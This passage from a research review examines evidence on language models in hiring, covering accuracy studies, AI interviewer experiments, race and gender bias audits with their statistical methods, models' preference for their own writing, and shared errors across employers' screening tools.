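The most direct test of a general-purpose model's choices comes from Eightfold, a recruitment software company that sells a competing product. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had language models score about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They checked the scores against whether the candidate had succeeded, for example by getting an on-site interview, an offer or the job.

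The best language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, scored a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eightfold's own program, Match Score, did so 85% of the time. But when the cutoff was set at each model's median score, GPT-4.1 nearly equaled Match Score (0.749 versus 0.753) on a measure that combines the share of selected candidates who were successful with the share of successful candidates who were selected.

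"Success" here means that an employer liked the candidate, not that the candidate did the job well. Match Score was trained on earlier hiring records, so part of its lead may come from imitating employers' habits. The test therefore belongs with the comparisons between models and people, even though it uses real hiring results.

The largest field experiment tested a model only as an interviewer. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm on about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardized test and made the hiring decision.

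Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Among those who accepted an offer, the AI's interviewees were 6% more likely to be employed after a month. Recruiters gave higher marks to interviews the AI had conducted and may have been more generous, but the retention result suggests that they didn't let in weaker people, who should have left sooner. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that hired workers' productivity did not decline. After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

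Random assignment avoids the problem of missing results. Because the two groups of applicants were alike at the start, the researchers could compare how many people in each were in the job a month later, without knowing how the rejected applicants would have done. The result supports using AI to collect information from applicants, but it is not evidence about whether a model would choose well among them.

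*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a model's judgment. The study used an AI interviewer from the recruitment platform micro1 that also rated each candidate's skills, but recruiters still drew up the shortlist. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed the interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether recruiters would see the AI's report. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which group they came from. When recruiters had seen the report, 46% of finalists passed, compared with 29% when they hadn't.

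That is a large difference, but with only 140 finalists, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. In a second experiment with 34,493 applicants, the difference was 20 points, but there were only 70 finalists, so chance could explain it. Whether someone passes an interview is again a human judgment, and Aka and colleagues have no data on productivity or on how long people stayed. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1.

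Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. A tool can assess the remaining applicants accurately and still lose good candidates this way. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied recorded interviews assessed by an AI. According to Aka and colleagues' summary of the experiment, requiring such an interview cut the number of applicants who continued by about 53% and deterred the best-qualified most.

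A few studies relate a model's own scores to later results. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* reports some evidence that a language model's personality scores from chatbot interviews helped predict work-related outcomes beyond what self-reports could. Lira and colleagues' essay scores, which came from a much older model, predicted university graduation only slightly better than guessing.

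None of these studies let a current general-purpose model choose among real applicants and then measured how well the people it chose did their jobs. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) review 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and warn that better predictions on stored hiring records don't prove that an employer will make better hires.

An employer could randomly split applicants into two groups, have the model shortlist from one and recruiters from the other, and compare the performance of those hired from each. But if about 40% of new hires turn out to be good, reliably detecting an improvement of 10 percentage points takes nearly 400 hires in each group, more than most employers make for one kind of job in a year.

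## Testing for differences by race and gender

An employer can check whether a tool treats equally qualified applicants alike, even without knowing who would do the job best. The usual method is the correspondence experiment, in which a tester submits applications that are identical except for a detail, most often the name, that signals race, gender or another trait. Some of these experiments on language models found that the models favor White men, others found that they favor women and minorities, and a careful test of current models found no difference that remained after statistical correction.

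### From job advertisements to language models

In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some résumés had names common among White Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. The résumés with White names got 50% more callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the difference at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. It also cites a larger experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points between applications to the same employer.

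An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice. A model normally keeps no memory from one request to the next, so a tester can submit both copies and compare the answers directly:

1. Collect real or invented applications and remove existing signs of race and gender.
2. Make one copy for each group, with names that people reliably connect with that group.
3. Submit each copy separately, with the same instructions.
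4. Compare the results within each pair.

For yes-or-no answers, only the pairs with two different results matter. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the White applicant passes, and c the number in which only the Black applicant passes. The gap in pass rates is (b − c)/n, and McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain it:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 24,024 pairs, only the White applicant passed in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap in pass rates is 2.12 percentage points and χ² is about 186, so chance does not plausibly explain it.

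### Conflicting results from older models

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers rather than writing answers. A screening program can use these models to pick the résumés whose numbers are most similar to the job description's. The researchers put different first names on 554 public résumés for nine occupations and selected the closest 10% for each job. White names were significantly overrepresented in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

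The 85.1% is the share of tests with a statistically significant difference, not the size of the difference. Each test covered well over a thousand combinations of name and résumé, so even a modest gap could be significant.

The result also depended on which names the researchers chose. In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often in ordinary text as the Black names, a ratio chosen to reflect the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have responded partly to how familiar a name was, which would still disadvantage applicants with rare names. *FAIRE* (2025) used the same public collection of résumés with models that score or rank applicants, and also reported noticeable differences by race and gender.

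Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found the opposite pattern, with slight advantages for women and non-White candidates. An earlier version, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, describes the method. The researchers took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They removed names, pronouns, colleges and mentions of a husband or wife, then made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four races and two genders. The models summarized each file and rated the candidate from 1 to 5.

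The pattern persisted with GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, so the model was probably not matching teachers to students by race. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the advantage comes from training meant to correct bias.

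An, Huang and colleagues found a third pattern in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025). They generated about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from real résumés, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. Women scored higher than equally qualified men, while many of the models scored Black men lower than White men. In the paper's 2024 version, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.379 points higher than White men, White women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants passed, these differences raised the pass rate by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for White women, and lowered it by 1.4 for Black men.

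### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues tested whether the direction of the bias had changed over time. They invented applicant profiles for 6,007 real entry-level job advertisements and asked 14 models to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White applicants by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92.

None of the 13 later models significantly favored White applicants. Seven favored Black applicants by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two others favored Black applicants by about 0.4 points, but these differences were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The remaining four showed no significant difference. Of the 12 later models with results for gender, ten favored women by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

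Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected the old bias and then moved toward neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-4o mini slightly favored Black applicants and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap. But the newest model in the experiment, GLM-5.1 from April 2026, had the second-largest gap in favor of Black applicants. The starting point of the trend is also based on only one model.

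The paper doesn't explain why the open model GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, even though both tests used the same prompt and the same kind of profile.

A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. In GPT-oss-120b's race test, only the White applicant passed in 1,382 pairs and only the Black applicant in 1,421, so the gap is nearly zero. But the two copies got different results in about 12% of all pairs. Because the pass rate was only 13%, an applicant who passed under one name failed under the other nearly half the time. Gao and colleagues don't report repeating identical requests, so these differences could come from individual names, variation between runs or both.

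### Putting the effects on one scale

Percentage points are hard to compare when pass rates differ. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 91% of applicants, so its 2.12-point gap meant roughly 92% against 90%. The employers in Boston and Chicago called back about 10% of White-named applicants and 6.5% of Black-named ones. One solution is to divide each difference by the standard deviation of the outcome. For a yes-or-no decision with an overall pass rate of p,

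standardized difference = gap / √(p(1 − p)).

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is 0.0212 / √(0.91 × 0.09) ≈ 0.07.

| Who decided | Group favored | Gap (percentage points) | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, 2004 experiment | White over Black | 3.2 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Gao and colleagues) | White over Black | 2.1 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Gao and colleagues) | Black over White | 3.0 | 0.06 |
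| Claude 3 Haiku (Gao and colleagues) | Women over men | 5.8 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (Gao and colleagues) | Neither race | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, cutoff of 80 (An and colleagues) | Black women over White men | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, cutoff of 80 (An and colleagues) | White men over Black men | 1.4 | 0.03 |

Gaebler and colleagues show exact effects only in charts, but they report in their supplemental material that hiring rates differ by a few percentage points, so their effects are probably in the same range. Wilson and Caliskan report shares of significant tests, which can't be converted.

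A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small by a common convention. Every effect in the table is below that, including the discrimination that gave applications with White names 50% more callbacks. The convention is therefore a poor guide to whether a gap in hiring matters.

### Why the same model gets different verdicts

GPT-3.5 appears in three of these experiments, and each produced a different pattern:

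| Experiment | Applications | Answer format | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real, for teaching jobs | Summary, then 1 to 5 | Women higher | Black applicants higher |
| An and colleagues | Randomly generated, entry-level | 0 to 100 | Women higher | Black men lower, Black women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Invented, entry-level | Yes or no | Men higher | White applicants higher |

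OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain part of the disagreement. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé experiments on the same version. The first found extensive racial and gender bias, while the second found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. Differences between versions therefore cannot explain all of the disagreement. The GPT-3.5 results also weaken the claim that bias reversed after 2023, because two of the three experiments in the table found that the model already favored women.

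The answer format is another possible cause. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which two models preferred candidates with women's names when choosing from a group but gave women lower salaries when judging one person at a time. Format can't be the only cause, though, because Lukk also lists six earlier audits in which models judged one person at a time, and two found an advantage for women or minorities while four found a disadvantage.

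To isolate the effect of the format, Lukk gave 14 models the same requests for charitable aid and had them rate each request from 1 to 5, rank several requests, or divide $10,000 among the requests. The requests described medical, rent or education costs and used names that signaled four races and two genders.

When the models rated requests one at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind White claimants. Hispanic claimants were 0.044 positions behind, which could be due to chance, and Black claimants were level with White claimants. Only Asian claimants were clearly favored in the ratings but disfavored in the rankings, and both effects were small.

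Lukk also varied how obvious the test was. In the transparent version, the requests in a group were identical except for the names, and a typical model split the money equally every time. In the disguised version, each claimant also described a different situation. A typical model then split the money equally in only 2% of the race comparisons, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Some of this increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, and random variation in the amounts would produce a positive average even without bias.

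The claimant's explanation mattered several times more than the name. For example, claimants whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than those who had caused it themselves, such as by quitting a job.

### The same test in hiring, lending and medical triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field, they paired each of 12 invented profiles with all 40 of the names Lukk had used, ten for each race. The five models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. Each model rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four. The experiment took 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests.

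The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. They made each of these four comparisons in every combination of three fields and three formats, for a total of 36 tests. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 tests, so the researchers had planned a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. After the correction, none of the differences was statistically significant.

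These are the results for Black applicants compared with White ones in hiring:

| Answer format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no (56% passed) | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking of four | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |

The reversal did not appear. The main comparison, which the researchers fixed in advance, was whether Black applicants in hiring did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, but its interval ran from −0.15 to +0.17, so this comparison alone could not rule out a reversal as small as Lukk's.

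The rating result is consistent with a slight advantage for Black applicants, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge. The advantage is 0.04 standard deviations, about half the size of Lukk's, and it was positive for four of the five models. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off, and when the researchers turned it on for two of them, the advantage fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

Being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by an average of 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. These estimates are too uncertain to show that list position mattered more than demographics. But an employer who checks only for racial bias could miss an effect of similar size that is easy to remove by shuffling the applicants.

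Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models. The differences were in the same direction as Lukk's, with Black claimants rated 0.193 points higher and Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower, but both could be due to chance. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the aid requests. It may also depend on forcing the model to choose, because Vohra and Ravikiran always allowed ties in rankings. An employer whose tool must rank every applicant without ties can't rely on their result.

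### What makes a finding of no difference informative

An experiment can find no difference because there is none or because it could not detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran's design shows how to tell these cases apart.

**Applicants of varied quality.** Because the models tied every group of otherwise identical applications, whether the name or only a hobby differed, those ties say nothing specific about race. The researchers therefore relied on groups in which the applicants differed in quality, where the models never tied all four. To keep quality from favoring any race, they rotated the names. In a simple version, four groups are enough to give every race each level of quality once:

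| Group | Strongest | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| 2 | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| 4 | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

If the model ignores names, each race should have the same average rank across the four groups. The tester has to rotate the applicants' places in the list in the same way.

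Varied quality also makes the test harder to recognize. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, models called 2% of the varied groups a fairness test, compared with 89% of the identical ones. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the figure for varied groups rose to 70%. But it was 74% for similar groups with no racial difference, so the list probably suggested the answer.

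**Balance between groups.** Vohra and Ravikiran made a mistake in a follow-up test of whether rewording the instructions affected the results. With one new wording, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants, about seven times the original difference and in the opposite direction.

The cause was the schedule that matched names with applications. It cycled through the 12 applications and 40 names in a regular pattern, and because 12 and 40 share a common factor, each application was paired with only some of the names. In a simpler case, a program assigns White and Black names alternately to applications numbered 1 to 12, so the odd-numbered applications always get White names. If those applications happen to be better, White applicants appear to have an advantage.

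The applications with Black names averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, and those with White names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the effect of the wording on the same applications, the difference shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. A new run that gave every application the same number of names from each group confirmed almost no effect. An employer can catch this error before running a test by scoring the applications without names and checking that each group's set has the same average.

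**The smallest detectable difference.** A test with few applicants will miss all but large gaps. If SE is the standard error of the measured difference, the smallest true difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

For hiring, the standard error was 0.023 points for ratings and 0.090 positions for rankings, so the test could reliably detect differences of at least 0.064 points and 0.25 positions. Lukk's ranking penalty was 0.067 positions. The first round of rankings could easily have missed a penalty that small, so finding none was only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

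An employer who tests yes-or-no answers in pairs can use the same formula. If the two copies get different results in a share q of n independent pairs, the standard error is about √(q/n). With GPT-3.5 Turbo, q was about 6%. At that rate, reliably detecting a gap of 4 percentage points takes about 300 pairs, a gap of 2 points takes 1,200, and a gap of half a point takes 19,000.

**Planted differences.** A tester can also add a known difference to the results and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings:

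| Planted difference | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger differences. Its estimates for the smaller ones were close to the planted values, but the intervals included zero, so a tester who didn't know a difference had been planted would have reported no difference. The disputed effects are about this small. This check doesn't show whether the models noticed the names. Gaebler and colleagues tested that separately by asking the models for each applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

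**An equivalence margin.** A significance test asks whether a difference could be zero. An equivalence test asks whether it is small enough to accept. The tester chooses a margin m before collecting the data and accepts equivalence only if the whole 90% interval,

difference ± 1.645 × SE,

lies between −m and m. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. For hiring ratings, the upper end of the interval was 0.084, just inside the margin. That rating difference was also slightly above zero by the uncorrected 95% interval. Both can be true, since a difference can be real and still smaller than the margin.

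The first hiring rankings failed the equivalence test because the interval reached 0.174 positions. The researchers disclose that they saw this result before deciding to add 600 groups of four to the original 150. The added groups cut the standard error to 0.027. The measured difference was 0.008 positions and the interval reached only 0.052, so the rankings passed. The researchers did not add groups to the lending and triage rankings, where a penalty the size of Lukk's could still exist.

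The ranking test's margin also doesn't match the groups it compares. The test compares Black and White applicants, but the margin is the penalty that Lukk found for Asian claimants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The test therefore shows that any gap between Black and White applicants in hiring rankings is small, but it doesn't rule out the penalty for Asian claimants that prompted the study.

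An employer shouldn't simply copy these margins. Lukk's effects were measured in charitable aid and don't establish how large a gap is acceptable in hiring. An employer can set a better margin by starting from the consequences of a gap, such as how many more applicants from one group would miss an interview each year.

### What tests with names can miss

A name is a weak signal of race. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check whether their models connected the names with the intended groups. If the models did not, that could explain some of the missing effect. Applications contain many other signals of race, and Castleman and colleagues found larger differences between groups when an award or organization indicated race than when only a name did. Lukk cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed positive views of African Americans when asked directly but made strongly negative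 associations with African American dialect. A personal statement or interview transcript can contain dialect even if the employer removes the name.

Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the teaching applications to test how much information about race and gender remained. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender about as well as before, and GPT-3.5's selection rates for the different groups changed little. A tool that ignores names could therefore pass a correspondence experiment and still treat groups differently because of something else in the applicants' files.

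Averages can also hide a disadvantage for a smaller group. In An and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5, Black men scored 0.303 points lower than White men, while Black women scored 0.379 points higher and White women 0.223 points higher. With men and women weighted equally, Black applicants averaged 0.038 points above White men, and White applicants averaged 0.112 points above them. The gap of 0.074 points is only about a quarter of the penalty for Black men, because Black women's higher scores offset most of it. Combining women and Black men into one minority group would even show an average advantage of about 0.1 points over White men. Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 comparisons treat race and gender separately, so they could miss this pattern in current models. Hoffmann and colleagues found a related problem with freelancers. Average scores were equal across groups, but the model weighed some qualifications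 slightly differently by group.

Small differences in average scores matter more when places are scarce. Suppose two groups are equally qualified and their scores follow bell curves, but one group's scores are 0.04 standard deviations higher on average. If half of the other group passes, the favored group's pass rate is about 3% higher in relative terms. If only 5% of the other group passes, the favored group's rate is 8% to 9% higher, and if only 1% passes, it is 11% higher.

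One model may also make decisions for many employers, so a gap too small to notice at one company can affect many people. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5's gaps could affect about 190,000 Black women, 820,000 White women and 150,000 Black men in the United States. These figures are too high for the tool's actual level of use. Dividing the 190,000 Black women by their 1.7-point gap gives about 11 million, roughly the number of Black women in the US labor force. The estimate therefore assumes that the tool screens nearly everyone, though An and colleagues say it would hold even if employers used AI only for entry-level jobs.

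There is much less evidence on other traits. Wilson and Caliskan cite a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT ranked a résumé that mentioned a disability-related award highest in only 25% of cases. None of the race and gender audits described here varied age. Gao and colleagues, for example, gave both applicants in a pair the same age.

Most of the experiments also use American names and job advertisements, so their results may not apply elsewhere. Hoffmann and colleagues found almost no average difference between European and Arabic names on a French marketplace, but they tested only one older model. In India, a surname can signal caste, and Japanese résumé forms have traditionally included a photograph and date of birth. Employers in these countries need test applications that vary those details, and local reviewers to confirm that people read them as intended.

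## When applicants and employers use the same models

A test of one tool on one pool of applicants doesn't account for how applicants and other employers use language models. Many applicants now use them to write their applications, and a screening model may favor text it wrote itself, a tendency researchers call self-preference. Other employers screen the same applicants with the same or similar models, so if one company's tool misjudges someone, the next company's tool may make the same mistake.

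### Two summaries of the same person

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested self-preference on 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest, within the usual length of the originals. They then gave a judging model two summaries of the same person, in random order, and had it pick the stronger. One summary was the judging model's own, and the other was either the original or another model's.

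Each gap reported here is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked its own summary minus the percentage in which it picked the other. A gap of 82 percentage points, for example, means that the judge picked its own summary in 91% of pairs and the other in 9%. Eight of the nine models picked their own summaries more often than the human ones, with gaps of 26 to 98 points.

The models may have chosen their own summaries because those summaries were better, so Xu and colleagues controlled for features of the writing, such as length, tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé. They fitted the same kind of equation that Freedman and Toni used for choices between two options, with these features as the attributes. It estimates the preference that remains when the two summaries match on every feature. For the five larger models, the remaining gap was 67 to 82 points, so they would still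 choose their own summary in 84% to 91% of such pairs.

The list of features cannot cover everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to pick their own summaries even where these people thought the human-written one was better.

The models favored their own summaries much less strongly over another model's than over human-written ones. After the same statistical controls, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own by 12 points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 over Llama's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when the human ratings were the standard. Most of the effect therefore seems to be a preference for any model's prose over a person's. An applicant who writes without a model's help is at a greater disadvantage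 than one who uses a different model from the employer's.

### The effect on a shortlist, and two remedies

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool held two résumés from each of five candidates, one with the candidate's own summary and one with a summary written by the model doing the judging. The model then chose four of the ten résumés. Those with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the widest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If these are relative differences, the résumés with the model's summary took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with two in an even split. But the paper uses the same wording elsewhere for percentage-point gaps. If these are percentage points too, they took about 2.6 to 3.5.

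The researchers tested two remedies separately. In one, they told the judge not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they had the judge vote with two very small models that showed little self-preference. The table shows their results, converted into the share of pairs in which the judge's own summary won.

| Judge | No remedy | Told to ignore the author | Vote of three |
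|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 81% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 65% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 80% | 65% |

The instruction is easy to add, but it helped two of the judges only a little. Voting helped more, but the two small models can outvote the large one whenever they agree, and the small models may be poor at recognizing a strong candidate. The bias figures do not measure any resulting drop in the quality of the choices.

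### What newer tests add

The judges in that experiment saw only the summaries, which gave writing style the most influence it could have. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, gave the judges more information. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 real CVs for each of ten job advertisements. Nine of these models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. The experiment included no letters written by people, so it compares the models only with each other as writers.

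When the judges saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. Letters by Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below the average. When the judges also saw the CV, Gemini's advantage fell to 0.12 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash then favored its own letters the most, by 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did not favor its own.

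Small gaps can still change who gets a place. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters from one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst combination, with Llama's letters for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2's for the weaker ones, the difference in tools pushed an average of 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. Even when everyone used the same writing model, about two dropped out.

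Pagan and colleagues argue that this harms poorer applicants, who cannot pay for the favored models. The two models that ran on a laptop did come last, but few applicants without a subscription have to rely on such a model, because companies also offer free versions of their online chatbots. Some of the preference may also be reasonable. The judges gave the most credit to letters that stayed close to the job advertisement. A recruiter might like that too, but no person rated the letters. However, the candidate's qualifications were the same whichever model wrote the letter.

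Other researchers doubt that these experiments measure self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that when a question is hard for the judge model, it may vote almost at random and so sometimes choose its own wrong answer. They replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model and checked how often the judge chose the replacement. In their reproductions of four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. The tasks included mathematics, coding and news summaries, but not hiring. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews this and related work and concludes that most reported self-preference may come from measurement flaws.

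AI polish may be only one of many presentation changes that affect a model's judgment. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, polishing both résumés in a pair reversed 40% of one small model's decisions. Damaging the layout reversed 47%, and turning bullet points into paragraphs reversed 38%.

An employer can test its own tool to find out which explanation applies. It could take perhaps 50 applications that people wrote without AI and have several models, including the screening model, polish each one without changing any facts. If only the screening model's own versions score higher, the tool favors its own writing. If all the polished versions score higher, it favors machine-written prose. In both cases, applicants who write for themselves are at a disadvantage. The test should give the tool the same documents it gets in real use.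 In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge most affected by the choice of writing model when it was given only letters, and the least affected when it was also given CVs.

### One wrong rejection or ten

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects such people 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one shared judgment, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both situations, so testing a single tool cannot show which one applies.

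Real tools lie between these extremes. Employers that use the same model still write different instructions and set different cutoffs, and the model's answers vary somewhat between runs. Employers that use different models are not fully independent either, because the models may share training data or design. Suppose that every tool rejects the same tenth of qualified applicants because it misreads something in their résumés, and that each tool independently rejects one in nine of the rest. Each tool still rejects 20% of qualified applicants overall, and only half of its errors are shared. But about one qualified applicant in ten is rejected by all ten tools, which is about a million times as many as if the errors were independent.

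### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

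Models from the same developer agreed more often in their errors. In the second collection, so did models with the same underlying design or a similar size. Highly accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so switching from one leading model to another gives an employer less independence than it might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

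Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the combinations themselves. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human rating. These errors correlated at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies.

That figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating shifts both models' measured errors in the same direction. If the human's and the two models' mistakes were independent and equally large, the measured correlation would still be 0.5.

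In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a different objection to the results on test questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and models that fail on the same hard questions may look more alike than they are. After they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement shrank sharply and sometimes became slightly negative. Some excess agreement remained in the larger collection, where models clustered by developer and family. Their correction can also hide shared errors, because if all the models studied are similar, a question that only this kind of model gets wrong will look hard.

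The distinction between difficulty and shared error matters less to an applicant. If every model finds a résumé hard to judge and underrates it, the applicant loses interviews whichever term researchers use for the cause.

### Simulated labor markets

In one simulation based on the résumé ratings, Kim and colleagues gave every employer the same job description and had each interview its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers picked their quarter at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a mix of models, about 20% got none. If all of them used one model with one fixed ranking, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same quarter.

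These percentages measure agreement, not error. Twenty perfect judges would also choose the same quarter of the applicants, and some of the excluded applicants were a poor fit for the job. The shared job description also makes the employers agree more than they would in a real market.

A second simulation limited the number of jobs. Sixty applicants competed for 30 employers with one place each, and each applicant had an order of preference among the employers. Using one model everywhere had mixed results:

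- The people who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better, because the same applicants received many offers and could choose among them.
- Employers did worse than with other ways of using the models, since the applicants whom people had rated highest were less likely to get a job.
- Applying widely helped less. Someone who applied to 30 employers instead of one was about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times when employers chose at random.

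The last result is good for people who have little time to apply, but bad for a qualified applicant whom the shared model underrates. Employers did best when they used the newest model from each company, even though those models agreed with each other more than randomly selected models did. So in this simulation, model accuracy mattered more to employers than model diversity.

### Whether a shared model shuts people out

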